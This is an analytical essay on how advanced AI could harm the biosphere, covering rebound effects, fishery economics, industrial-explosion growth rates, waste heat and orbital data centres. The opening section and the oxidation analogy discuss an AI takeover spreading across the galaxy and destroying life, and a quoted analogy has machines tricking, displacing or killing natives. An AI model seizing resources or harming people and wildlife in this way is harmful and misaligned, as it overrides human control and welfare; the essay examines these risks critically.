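AISafety.info's article ends with the AI spreading across the Milky Way, enclosing or putting out the stars in a growing sphere of darkness. If this happened often, astronomers should be able to see it. Machines that used all of a star's light would still have to give off heat, so a galaxy full of them would look dim in visible light and unusually bright in infrared. No one has found a galaxy that clearly fits this description.

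We have not seen machines expanding through space, which is some evidence that such expansions are rare, but there could be other reasons. Perhaps technological civilisations hardly ever arise, or we are among the first. We would also have little warning of a very fast expansion. If machines set out from a galaxy 100 million light-years away at 99% of the speed of light, the light from their departure would reach us after 100 million years, and the machines about a million years later. Few observers would happen to live during that interval.

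An AI could destroy life on Earth without reaching another star. The absence of dark galaxies is evidence against the most extreme part of the prediction, but it has little bearing on the rest.

### The Great Oxidation Event

Life on Earth has already been through something like a takeover. About 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen began to build up in the air. It came from cyanobacteria, microbes that use sunlight to split water and release oxygen as waste. Many other microbes could not tolerate the gas. An observer at the time might have predicted that the air would become poisonous and little besides cyanobacteria would survive.

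This was partly correct, because the descendants of those microbes live inside the cells of every green plant and still capture most of the sunlight that life uses. But the world also became far richer. Organisms that burn sugar with oxygen get about 15 times as much energy from it as those that ferment it, and animals eventually evolved. Microbes that oxygen harms still live in mud and in animals' guts. An AI takeover might also look like the end of nature at first but lead to something more varied.

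The comparison with cyanobacteria is most useful for thinking about an AI's side effects. Cyanobacteria poisoned other organisms by producing oxygen, but organisms survived wherever the oxygen did not reach. Microbes deep in the Earth's crust might similarly survive an AI's waste heat or pollution. Unlike cyanobacteria, however, an AI could deliberately enter that habitat if it had a use for it.

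The waste oxygen was also much more useful to life than waste heat is. Oxygen was poisonous to many organisms, but others evolved to use it, whereas no known organism can live on warmth alone.

Recovery was also slow. The first animals appeared well over a billion years after oxygen began to build up. Land plants probably have less than two billion years left before the Sun makes the Earth too hot for them, so a recovery as long as the last one could take up most of the remaining time.

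Life's history may include a more complete takeover. All known organisms store their genes in DNA, or in the related molecule RNA if viruses count as organisms, and they use almost the same genetic code. If early life included rivals with a different chemistry, none are known to have survived. The world still became varied, because the survivors were living things that diversified into organisms as different as mosses and whales. Machines might diversify too, and someone who values complexity of any kind could welcome that. But it would be a recovery of nature only if the machines counted as living things or left room for some.

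## Why greater efficiency can deplete nature faster

Even an AI with no goals of its own could speed up the loss of nature by doing its owners' work cheaply. If it finds a way to make goods with less fuel, land or metal, the goods get cheaper and people buy more of them, sometimes so many more that total resource use rises. AI can also make it cheaper to catch fish, cut timber or find ore. Getting more planks from each log may spare some trees, but a faster chainsaw saves the logger time without reducing the wood needed for each plank.

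### Jevons and coal

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that Britain would not use less coal just because its steam engines needed less for the same work. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) quotes his view that it is "wholly a confusion of ideas" to equate economical use with lower consumption. Better engines made steam power cheaper, so people found more uses for it.

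Economists now call this the rebound effect and measure it as a share of the expected saving. If the rebound is large enough to raise total use, they call it backfire, or the Jevons paradox.

Whether efficiency backfires depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose engines become g times as efficient, and fuel is the only cost of running them. Each unit of work then needs 1/g as much fuel and costs 1/g as much, so people buy g^e times as much work. Total fuel use changes by:

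g^e × 1/g = g^(e − 1)

With engines twice as efficient (g = 2), someone who ignored the extra demand would expect fuel use to halve:

| Elasticity e | Work done | Fuel used | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 41% |
| 1 | 2 times | 1 times | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times | 1.41 times | 183% |

In the top row, fuel use falls by 29% instead of 50%, so 41% of the expected saving is lost. If the elasticity is above 1, fuel use rises, which is called backfire.

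But fuel is rarely the only cost. If it makes up 30% of the price of a service, doubling fuel efficiency lowers the price by only 15%. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, at which people would use about 28% more of the service, fuel use would still fall by 36%.

AI may increase the use of materials when it saves labour instead of materials. Suppose robots halve the price of a wooden table, but each table still needs the same amount of wood. With a demand elasticity of 0.5, people buy 1.41 times as many tables, and wood use rises by the same factor. Wood use rises at any elasticity above zero because no saving of wood per table offsets the extra demand.

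*From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025) notes that higher yields make a crop more profitable, which can increase the total land farmers use for it. This matters a great deal for wildlife. The formula shows when it would happen if we substitute land for fuel in it and assume that the cost of farming a hectare stays the same. If yields double everywhere and world demand for the crop has an elasticity of 0.5, farmers need only 0.71 times as much land.

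But one exporting region can face a much higher elasticity, because foreign buyers will switch to its crop if it is cheaper. If yields double only there and the elasticity is 3, the region will farm 2² = 4 times as much land. Its farmers may clear a rainforest while their competitors abandon fields elsewhere. Nature could be worse off even if the world's total farmland shrinks, because an abandoned wheat field does not replace the species lost with a rainforest.

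### Rebound across the economy

The formula covers a single product, but efficiency also changes what people spend on other things. The owner of a more efficient car may drive further or spend the savings on a flight. If many drivers need less petrol, its price falls and other people buy more.

*Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 estimates of all these effects together. Twenty-one came from models that simulate how prices and production adjust throughout an economy, and their average rebound was 58%. The other 12 used different methods, including statistical analysis of past energy use, and averaged 71%. With a 58% rebound, an improvement that engineers expect to save 100 units of energy saves 42.

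Estimates of the rebound vary widely. In one model of Scotland, greater efficiency increased energy use, with a rebound above 130%, while a similar model of the whole United Kingdom gave about 30%. Brockway and colleagues attribute most of the difference to trade, since Scotland sells a lot of electricity to England and Wales. The results also depend heavily on how easily firms can use energy in place of labour or machines, which economists have not measured well.

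Brockway and colleagues gave particular weight to one global study, which estimated a rebound of about 50%. At that rate, efficiency would save about half of what engineers expect. They also singled out a promising statistical study of the United States that found a rebound of about 100% after four years, which would eventually eliminate the savings.

Economists have argued about backfire for decades. *A Simple extension of Dematerialization Theory* (2016) reports that Jevons and the later economists Daniel Khazzoom and Leonard Brookes thought it was inevitable, while others deny that it happens. The paper calls backfire "at least a reasonable hypothesis".

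Based on growth rates from Brockway and colleagues, the world's economic output rose about 4.2-fold between 1971 and 2018, while the energy that consumers and businesses used rose about 2.3-fold. The world used less energy for each dollar of output but more in total. These totals don't show how much of the increase came from efficiency. Some of the growth would have happened without better engines or light bulbs, because the population grew and people had other ways to become richer. To measure the rebound, economists have to estimate how much energy the world would have used without the efficiency gains.

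Most of the rebound estimates are below 100%, so greater efficiency probably still saves some energy. But these estimates come from economies in which people did most of the work. Brockway and colleagues note that rebound could be larger if a technology also makes other inputs more productive. AI could do this in almost every industry.

### AI's own electricity

AI's own electricity use looks like a clear case of backfire. Google reported that the energy needed for a typical text prompt in its Gemini apps fell 33-fold over one year. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) compares this fall with the company's rising energy demand. Luccioni and colleagues report that Nvidia shipped 3.7 million AI chips in 2024, over a million more than the year before, even though the chips had become more efficient.

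The IEA figures in the section on AI's present footprint allow a rough test. Energy use per AI task fell about tenfold in a year, while electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50%. If the fall in cost caused all of the growth, then:

10^(e − 1) = 1.5, so e = 1.18

An elasticity of 1.18 would mean backfire. But much of the growth had other causes. People now use AI to make videos and write whole programs, which earlier models did badly or not at all. They might have started doing so even if the energy used per task had not fallen. The IEA says that the main AI companies reported three times as many active users as a year earlier, and some of the new users probably came because the models had improved or a friend had recommended them. Without knowing how much of the growth came from lower costs, we cannot tell whether the true elasticity is above or below 1.

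In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of AI models. Several companies often sell the same model, and their prices change from day to day. From these changes, the economists estimated a price elasticity just above 1 for each combination of model and seller.

The elasticity for the whole market is probably lower than this, because when one seller cuts its price, some of its new sales come from competitors and do not add to the total. So although this figure also suggests a slight backfire, Demirer and colleagues conclude that there is "limited scope" for the Jevons paradox in the short run. They call the estimates preliminary because they could not completely separate the effect of prices on demand from the effect of demand on prices.

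A study of daily price changes also misses the slow changes that worried Jevons most. Factories needed years to take up steam power, and companies may take just as long to reorganise their work around cheap AI. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of AI as capable as the best of 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold, but the average price customers paid per token had hardly changed. Many customers had moved to better models, which often need more computing, so counting tokens alone would underestimate the rebound.

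Some researchers are more certain. *Expert Assessment* (2025) argues that companies systematically reinvest efficiency gains in expansion, so total resource use rises. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) predicts that even if hardware became ten times as efficient and software a thousand times, users would probably spend the gains on longer reasoning and wider use. Both may be right, but similar forecasts have failed before. Luccioni and colleagues cite Jonathan Koomey and Eric Masanet, who point out that people expected computers' energy use to soar during the internet boom around 2000. It did not, partly because data centres became much more efficient. Luccioni and colleagues reply that AI may not follow the same path.

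### Open-access fishing

When AI makes harvesting cheaper, the effect on nature is more direct, because catching a tonne of fish with half the effort still removes a tonne of fish. The standard model is named after H. Scott Gordon and Milner Schaefer, who developed its economics and biology in the 1950s. It describes an open-access fishery, where anyone may fish.

FAO's *Bioeconomic Models*, a chapter in a manual from the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization, sets out three relations:

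growth per year = r × B × (1 − B ÷ K)

catch per year = q × f × B

profit per year = (p × q × B − c) × f

B is the stock, the total weight of fish in the sea, and K is the largest stock the habitat can support. The growth rate r is how fast a very small stock would grow. Fishers spend f days at sea, and each day they catch a share q of the stock, so q measures how efficient they are. A tonne of fish sells for p, and a day at sea costs c.

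New boats join as long as a day's catch sells for more than the day costs, and boats leave when it sells for less. The stock therefore settles where the two are equal:

B = c ÷ (p × q)

Suppose the habitat can support 100,000 tonnes and the growth rate is 0.4. Fish sell for $1,000 a tonne, a day at sea costs $2,000, and a boat catches 0.00005 of the stock per day. The stock settles at 2,000 ÷ (1,000 × 0.00005) = 40,000 tonnes, where a boat catches two tonnes a day and just covers its costs. The stock grows by 0.4 × 40,000 × 0.6 = 9,600 tonnes a year, which is also the yearly catch.

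Suppose an AI predicts where the fish will be, and every boat catches twice as much per day. At first, the same number of days at sea brings in 19,200 tonnes a year, twice as much as the stock grows. The profits attract more boats, and the stock shrinks until a day at sea again brings in only two tonnes. By then the stock is down to 20,000 tonnes and the yearly catch is 6,400. The better technology has halved the stock and eventually reduced the catch by a third.

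| Catching efficiency | Stock (tonnes) | Yearly catch (tonnes) | Days at sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the original | 80,000 | 6,400 | 3,200 |
| Original | 40,000 | 9,600 | 4,800 |
| Twice | 20,000 | 6,400 | 3,200 |
| Four times | 10,000 | 3,600 | 1,800 |
| Ten times | 4,000 | 1,536 | 768 |

Better gear increases the catch while fish are plentiful. Once the stock falls below 50,000 tonnes, the size at which it grows fastest, further improvements reduce both the stock and the catch. Boats also spend fewer days at sea, so an official who counted only fishing days might think the pressure on the fish had eased.

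Fishing boats have been getting more efficient for decades, thanks to stronger engines, sonar and satellite navigation. Estimates of the gain are often around 2–4% a year. At 3% a year, efficiency doubles in about 23 years, slowly enough for people to miss the change. AI could speed this up, and it could also cut costs by replacing crews. If a day at sea cost half as much, the stock would settle at the same 20,000 tonnes as if boats were twice as efficient.

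The model never predicts extinction, because the last fish would cost too much to find. FAO warns that this is correct only if the remaining stock is large enough to keep reproducing. If the fish in the example needed a stock of at least 15,000 tonnes to breed successfully, they would survive boats twice as efficient but not boats four times as efficient. Fish that gather in large shoals may also stay easy to catch as their numbers fall, especially if software can locate the shoals.

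The same reasoning applies to wild meat, timber and other living resources that nobody controls. Cheaper mineral extraction can also spread mining to new places, including the sea floor. According to *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026), exploration with AI could make deep-sea mining cheaper and find more deposits. Luccioni and colleagues describe a deal in which Microsoft and Exxon Mobil would use AI to produce an extra 50,000 barrels of oil a day in Texas and New Mexico. This is only about 0.05% of world oil consumption, but many companies could make similar deals.

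### Would a single AI owner conserve?

If one AI owned the whole fishery, it would have a reason to leave more fish in the sea. Every extra boat makes fish scarcer for the others. In an open-access fishery, each skipper ignores most of this cost, while a single owner bears all of it. An owner that cared as much about future profits as about present ones would keep the stock at:

B = K ÷ 2 + c ÷ (2 × p × q)

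In the example, this is 70,000 tonnes instead of 40,000. The owner would send boats out for 2,400 days a year, half as many as under open access, and make $3.6 million a year, while the competing skippers make nothing. If boats became twice as efficient, the owner would let the stock fall only to 60,000 tonnes. The owner would never fish the stock below 50,000 tonnes, however good the technology became.

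But few owners value a dollar in ten years as much as a dollar today, because they could invest today's dollar. The discount rate measures how much less they value later money. *Bioeconomic equilibriums*, a short teaching text, gives the rule that an owner should leave another tonne in the sea if the extra yearly profit from doing so, divided by the discount rate, is more than the profit from catching that tonne now.

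Suppose fishing costs nothing and the stock is 20,000 tonnes. One more tonne left in the sea adds 0.4 × (1 − 2 × 20,000 ÷ 100,000) = 0.24 tonnes to each year's growth. At a discount rate of 5%, this gain is worth 0.24 ÷ 0.05 = 4.8 tonnes today, so the owner lets the stock grow to 43,750 tonnes, where another tonne would add only 0.05 tonnes a year. An owner with a discount rate of 20% would let it grow only to 25,000 tonnes.

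At a discount rate above 40%, the owner would leave no fish in the sea. An extra tonne can never add more than 0.4 tonnes a year, so selling it is always more profitable than leaving it there. *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (Clark, 1973) is known for showing that, if harvesting costs nothing, extinction maximises profit when the discount rate is higher than the stock's growth rate.

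Few fish stocks face discount rates that high, but many animals and trees grow far more slowly. Suppose a whale population is worth $1 million and grows by at most 3% a year. Its owner could take at most $30,000 worth of whales a year without reducing their number. If the owner killed them all and invested the $1 million at 5%, the investment would earn $50,000 a year forever.

Harvesting costs can save some of these animals, because even an impatient owner will not hunt a whale that costs more to catch than it sells for. In the fishery, these costs keep the stock from being fished below 40,000 tonnes with the original boats and 20,000 tonnes with boats twice as efficient. An AI that made harvesting almost free would remove most of this protection, including for species with a responsible legal owner.

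How much of a resource is left also matters. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser, in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, assumed that the benefit of a harvest does not rise in proportion to its size, as when a large catch drives down the price. Under that assumption, if the discount rate was above the growth rate, extinction was the best plan only for small initial stocks. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, found that if a species cannot recover below some minimum number and its initial stock is small enough, killing the rest is the best plan at any discount rate. An AI would inherit many species that people have already reduced to a small fraction of their former numbers, so even a patient AI might kill off some of them if profit was its only reason to keep them.

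An AI that expects to run for thousands of years might still deplete nature quickly, because its discount rate would depend on what else it could invest in, as well as on its patience. If robot factories could double in number every year, a resource used to build them would earn 100% a year. No forest grows that fast, so even an AI that cared equally about every future century might cut the trees now and plant new ones later.

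This argument does not fully apply if one AI controls the whole planet. The whale owner sells to a buyer, but the AI would have nobody to sell to and could not turn whale meat into factories. It would kill the whales only if it had a use for them. As the only owner, it would also avoid harvesting timber wastefully, but it might still want the forest's land.

### Many competing AIs

If many AIs share a fishery, they face the same problem as human skippers. In the example with a discount rate of 5%, leaving one more tonne in the sea was worth 4.8 tonnes to a single owner. If 50 AIs fish equally, each can expect about a fiftieth of that, or roughly 0.1 tonnes, whereas an AI that catches the tonne today gets all of it. Even if every AI understood ecology perfectly and wanted the fishery to last, each would still do better by fishing more than its share.

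AIs might be better than people at making agreements. They could share a live map of every boat, check one another's records and set penalties in advance. If the 50 AIs were copies with the same goal, they could behave like a single owner, because any copy's catch would serve that goal equally well.

But AIs that work for rival companies have less in common, even if they are copies of the same model. Each may follow its own client's instructions, and a client who is losing money may tell it to leave the agreement. AIs that never signed the agreement could also start fishing. They would have a stronger reason to do so if the agreement kept the stock at 70,000 tonnes, because every day at sea would be more profitable.

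### What breaks the link

A cap on total use can stop efficiency from increasing harm. If a government limits coal burning to 100 million tonnes a year, more efficient engines let people do more with that coal but do not increase the total. In the example fishery, a stock of 40,000 tonnes grows by 9,600 tonnes a year before fishing, so a catch limit of 8,000 tonnes a year would let it recover to about 72,000 tonnes. Boats twice as efficient would then catch the same 8,000 tonnes at lower cost.

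The limit has to be set before the stock falls too far. If the stock had already fallen to 20,000 tonnes, it would grow by only 6,400 tonnes a year, and boats could fish it to extinction without exceeding the limit. Governments also have to enforce the limit. AI can help them, for example by finding unlicensed boats in satellite images, but it can also help the owners of those boats avoid patrols.

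Governments can also use taxes to offset the savings from greater efficiency. If engines become twice as efficient and a tax doubles the price of coal, steam power costs the same as before. People then have no reason to use more of it, and coal use halves. According to Brockway and colleagues, a 2019 IEA scenario for meeting climate goals included higher fuel taxes to stop drivers' costs from falling. A landing tax works similarly. If boats become twice as efficient, a tax of $500 on each tonne of fish landed halves what fishers earn per tonne, and the stock stays at 40,000 tonnes.

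The tax has to fall on the resource that needs protection. *Position* (2026) defends a tax on AI tokens, mainly to address economic risks such as unemployment. It considers the objection that the tax would hold back the extra demand that cheaper AI creates, and suggests starting the tax only once AI has transformed economic growth. Someone worried about rebound would welcome lower demand for computing, but a token tax would hardly protect the sea, because a fishing company may need very few tokens to find a great many fish.

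Property rights can end the race between boats to catch fish. *Fisheries bioeconomics* (Seijo, Defeo and Salas, 1998) notes that economists often recommend them to prevent overfishing, but says they must be part of a wider system of management. One reason is Clark's result that an owner can profit by wiping out a slow-growing species. Another is that owners have little reason to protect animals that nobody buys, such as turtles that drown in fishing nets.

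Resource use can also stop growing because people have enough. If people wanted only 6,000 tonnes of the fish a year, whatever the price, boats would catch no more than that, and the stock would settle at about 82,000 tonnes however efficient the boats were. Demand for food is somewhat like this, although people often switch to meat as they get richer, and meat takes more land to produce. Demand for computing may have no such limit.

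## How fast an automated economy could press on the biosphere

If demand for computing has no limit, the pressure on nature can grow as fast as people or machines can build new mines, factories and power plants. The supply of workers now limits that pace, because new factories need staff. Some researchers expect an "industrial explosion", very fast growth in physical production once AI and robots can build more robots and factories without human labour.

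### Three stages

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar set out the idea in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, and the two call their work a rough research note. They divide the explosion into three stages:

- AI-directed human labour: AI watches people work through cameras and microphones and tells them how to do it better. More productive workers might double output, better-run firms might triple it, and office workers who move to manual jobs might double it again. Davidson and Hadshar round the total to ten times today's output.
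- Autonomous robot factories: robots do all the physical work, including making more robots. Their number might double about once a year at first. The most recent doubling took six years.
- Nanotechnology: very small machines build a wide range of structures, and their number might double in days or weeks. The evidence is biological, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rats in about six weeks.

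The yearly figure comes from two estimates. The first is based on American manufacturers, which add about $2.60 of value a year for every $5.40 of buildings and machines they use. At that rate, they would need about two years to produce as much capital as they have, though better management by AI might cut that to a year or less. The second is based on a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. Including the cost of new factories raises this to one or two years, and cheap AI labour lowers it to about one.

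Growth would then speed up. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate doubles. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first three take a year each. The next three take 18 months in all, the three after that nine months, and so on. After 15 doublings, less than six years from the start, there would be 33,000 times as many robots, and the next doubling would take 11 days. Land or energy would probably run short before then.

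Even the first stage, which needs no robots, could be very bad for wildlife unless the harm per unit of output fell sharply.

### Yearly doubling from industrial statistics

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, made a more detailed estimate in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. He added the machines and buildings each industry needs and how fast they wear out, and replaced all human workers in the model with robots and computers. He then calculated the fastest rate at which such an economy could copy itself.

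A made-up example shows the principle. If 100 machines make new ones at a rate of 70 a year while 11 a year wear out, the stock grows at a rate of 0.59 a year. With continuous compounding, it doubles in:

ln 2 ÷ 0.59 = 1.2 years

That growth rate is one of the results in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, Binder's full calculation:

| How hard factories run | Everything reinvested | Part of output consumed |
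|---|---|---|
| As in a national emergency | 1.2 years | 2.2 years |
| Every hour of the week | 9 months | 1.2 years |

These doubling times assume that AI can do all human work, that a robot body costs $30,000, and that technology does not otherwise improve. They also allow for poorer ores and construction delays. With today's technology, an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double.

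Growth would take time to reach the yearly rate, because today's economy has few robots and makes many things that a growing machine economy would not need. In Binder's model of the transition, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years, then again in another two.

Readers of Binder's calculation raised several possible bottlenecks. One thought advanced chip factories would be too hard to double every year. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital required, but said he had not investigated the question in detail. Another reader pointed out that four hours of battery storage is not nearly enough to make solar power reliable, and Binder agreed.

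A third reader asked who would buy all the goods, given that nobody needs a new car every other day. One reply was that countries might build for an arms race. Another compared the machine economy to automated factories on an alien planet with native "critters". If the critters sit on something useful, the builders can trade with them, trick them, push them out or kill them. The critters stand for people, but wild animals would be worse off because they cannot trade.

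Some jobs may also resist automation. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. That is just over four doublings, enough to transform most landscapes. Someone who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal little about how likely it is. The comment is fair because input-output tables cannot show whether AI will ever do all human work or whether governments would allow the growth.

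### The heat from machines

Nearly all the energy machines use ends up as heat. In 1969 the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko calculated that, at the growth rates of his time, this waste heat would be comparable to the energy from the Sun within two hundred years.

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put today's waste heat at 0.04 watts per square metre, averaged over the Earth's surface. The greenhouse gases that people have added trap about 2.7 watts per square metre. If energy use grows until its heat matches the greenhouse effect, it must double about six times:

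log₂(2.7 ÷ 0.04) = 6.1

At 1% growth a year, energy use would take about 420 years to increase 67.5-fold (ln(67.5) ÷ ln(1.01)). If it doubled every year, it would take about six years.

Balbi and Lingam also give a formula for the warming:

warming ≈ T × Q ÷ [(1 − A) × S]

T is the Earth's average temperature (288 K), Q is the waste heat per square metre, A is the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects (0.3), and S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre). For waste heat of 2.7 watts per square metre, the warming is 288 × 2.7 ÷ (0.7 × 1,360) = 0.8 °C.

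This leaves out feedbacks, such as warmer air holding more water vapour, which traps more heat. If their strength matches the usual central estimate, the same heating would eventually warm the Earth by about 2 °C.

The next table extends the calculation, using the exact version of the formula for large amounts of heat:

| Waste heat (W/m²) | Warming before feedbacks | Doublings from today | Years at 1% growth |
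|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 0.8 °C | 6 | 420 |
| 20 | 6 °C | 9 | 630 |
| 172 | 42 °C | 12 | 840 |
| 432 | 85 °C | 13 | 930 |

Balbi and Lingam cite a model in which rapid warming of about 6 °C could cause a global collapse of biodiversity, because species depend on one another. They expect the Earth to start losing its water at 42 °C of warming. The last row is the "Kelvin Limit" in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026), where the surface reaches the boiling point of water. Forests and almost all animals would be gone long before that.

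More efficient machines would only delay these dates. If they released a tenth as much heat for the same output, the economy would reach the level in each row about three doublings later. The delay would be more than 200 years at 1% growth, but only a little over three years if the economy doubled every year.

*On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) concludes that such limits rule out explosive economic growth from AI. The table supports a weaker conclusion, that yearly doubling could not last much longer than a decade on Earth but could do enormous damage before it stopped.

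Fossil fuels could not produce this much heat for long. An economy that gave off 2.7 watts per square metre would use about 4 × 10²² joules a year, roughly the energy in all the world's reserves of coal, oil and gas. Carbon dioxide would be the larger problem well before waste heat reached that level. Waste heat would be the main danger only if the machines ran on nuclear power, or on solar power beamed down from space.

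### Solar power and land

Solar panels on the ground add less heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of the same sunlight anyway. Extra heat comes from the light that the ground used to reflect and the darker panels absorb. In Balbi and Lingam's ideal case of perfectly black and perfectly efficient panels, it is 30% of the energy produced. They treat this as a lower bound, since real panels turn only part of the light into electricity. For a real panel, the rough formula is:

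extra heat per unit of electricity = (ground reflectivity − panel reflectivity) ÷ panel efficiency

Suppose a solar panel reflects 10% of sunlight and is 20% efficient. On desert that reflects 35%, it adds (0.35 − 0.10) ÷ 0.20 = 1.25 units of heat for each unit of electricity. A nuclear plant that is one-third efficient adds three units. If the panel replaces forest that reflects 12%, it adds only 0.1 units. An AI that wanted to limit direct heating would have a reason to put panels on forests instead of deserts, although clearing the forests would release carbon and destroy far more life.

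Land would also run short quickly. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* estimates that advanced panels on all the world's land would supply 6,000 terawatts (TW, trillions of watts). That is about 45 watts per square metre, compared with about 10 for a present-day solar farm:

| Average power | Land with present-day solar farms | Land with advanced panels |
|---|---|---|
| 18 TW, roughly today's total energy use | 1.8 million km² (1.4%) | 0.4 million km² (0.3%) |
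| 100 TW | 10 million km² (8%) | 2.2 million km² (1.7%) |
| 1,000 TW | 100 million km² (76%) | 22 million km² (17%) |
| 6,000 TW | 4.5 times all land | All land |

Solar farms on a small part of the world's deserts could supply all the energy used today. The Sahara, at about 9 million square kilometres, could supply five times that much, but this allows only a little over two doublings of energy use. If people were gone and the machines put solar farms on all the old farmland, they would fill it after fewer than five doublings. After about six, solar farms like today's would cover all land, and floating panels on every ocean would allow fewer than two more.

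Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* gives a higher ceiling, with solar power on Earth raising energy use about 3,000-fold. That is more energy than the sunlight that falls on land, so some would have to be collected at sea. Even so, energy use would reach this ceiling in fewer than 12 doublings.

The energy needed to make solar panels slows this growth at present, because a new panel takes about a year to generate that much energy. *Part 4* describes much lighter panels, built to last one year instead of 25, that could let the power system double every ten days to a month. Mining for these panels would add to the harm from land use. A 1,000 TW system would contain 884 million tonnes of copper, and miners process about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper. The copper alone would therefore require about 177 billion tonnes of rock, more than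 all the material people now extract in a year. If the machines did not recycle these one-year panels, they would have to mine that much again every year.

### Four paths and a tenth boundary

Two recent papers argue that AI's heat is already an urgent danger. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, describe four possible paths for the heat that civilisation gives off:

- Without AI, the economy grows until its heat passes a limit and ecosystems collapse.
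- On the "centrist" path, AI saves energy, and people spend all the savings on more AI and economic growth.
- On the "environmentalist" path, people keep a large part of the savings, so total heat falls.
- On the "accelerationist" path, AI grows until its heat is just below the limit.

Zhu and Zhu prefer a path close to the centrist one. They did not fit the curves to data, and they give no figure for the limit. In their illustration, the savings from AI are largest when AI manages about three times as much production as people do now, and AI exceeds the limit at about ten times as much. Both numbers are examples, so the paths illustrate what could happen but not which path is likely or when it would occur.

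The sequel has numbers. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, start from the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy the planet absorbs and the energy it sends back to space. They put it at 1.36 watts per square metre, or 2.19 × 10²² joules a year. They take the Earth to be 0.3 °C below 1.5 °C of warming and multiply this by its heat capacity:

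0.3 × 4.76 × 10²³ = 1.42 × 10²³ joules

1.42 × 10²³ ÷ 2.19 × 10²² = 6.5 years

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion that ecosystems will collapse in 6.5 years depends on two doubtful assumptions.

Nearly all of the imbalance is solar energy that greenhouse gases keep in, but Zhu and Zhu treat it as waste heat from human activity. All human waste heat equals about 3% of the imbalance, and the electricity that data centres used in 2025 equals less than 0.01%. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that carbon emissions are still the main cause and that AI's heat is minor, but their equation for the imbalance includes only waste heat and AI's reductions in it.

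They also assume that ecosystems collapse irreversibly at 1.5 °C of warming. Governments adopted that figure as a goal in the Paris Agreement, but scientists have not found a single temperature at which the world's ecosystems collapse together. Damage to nature increases as the Earth warms, and some ecosystems, such as coral reefs, are in great danger at 1.5 °C.

*Part II* revises the four paths. Without AI's help, the world uses up the heat budget in 6.5 years, while runaway AI growth uses it up in four or five. On a third path, a shortage of electricity keeps AI's heat and its savings in balance. On the "restorative" path, AI works mainly on cutting waste and greenhouse warming, until the planet is losing heat.

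For the runaway path to shorten 6.5 years to five, AI would have to add an average of about 200 TW of heat from now on. Shortening it to four would take about 430 TW. These are roughly 10 and 20 times all the energy people use today. Data centres now average about 0.06 TW. Even Binder's industrial explosion would be too slow, because electricity alone takes four years to double for the first time.

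Zhu and Zhu propose adding AI's heat to the nine existing planetary boundaries. They would measure it as AI's new waste heat minus the heat and greenhouse warming that AI prevents. But they set the limit at the heat that would bring the Earth to 1.5 °C of warming, and the climate boundary already covers warming. A separate limit on waste heat could become useful if machines ran on nuclear power at a hundred times today's scale, because the planet could then overheat even without carbon emissions.

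### Moving computers into orbit

Data centres in orbit would need no land, and nearly all their heat would go straight into space. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) lists several current efforts, including Google's Suncatcher study, a SpaceX filing with the American communications regulator, and Nvidia computing hardware for space.

Turyshev, who works at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculated what it would take to supply computers in orbit with one megawatt. They would need about 5,640 square metres of solar panels, far less than the 100,000 or so for a solar farm on the ground, because sunlight in orbit is stronger and almost constant. But there is no air or water to carry heat away, so they would also need about 2,500 square metres of radiators. A perfect radiator gives off:

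heat per m² = σ × T⁴

Here σ is a physical constant and T is the radiator's temperature in kelvins. A radiator at 350 K (77 °C) gives off 1.85 times as much heat as one of the same size at 300 K, so it needs little more than half the area to give off the same amount. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) points out that better maintenance cannot remove this limit, because the chips have a maximum operating temperature.

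Launch costs are a larger obstacle for now. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, a one-megawatt data centre would weigh 40 tonnes. Turyshev calculates that building and launching it could cost at most $250–1,000 per kilogram for it to compete with data centres on the ground. Launch alone costs about $3,400 per kilogram on SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. He thinks orbital computers could be useful sooner for processing data that satellites collect, which would reduce how much has to be sent to Earth.

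Running AI in orbit could become cheaper. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes a 16-megawatt satellite that saves weight by combining solar cells, chips and radiators in the same panels. The satellite would need custom versions of almost every part, and the paper's temperature estimates assume nearly ideal conditions.

Zhu and Zhu are less consistent about putting data centres in orbit. In their first paper, they call it the obvious long-term solution, provided a data centre runs long enough to make up for the heat of its launch. In the second, they say launches and poor cooling rule it out as a way to relieve the planet at a meaningful scale.

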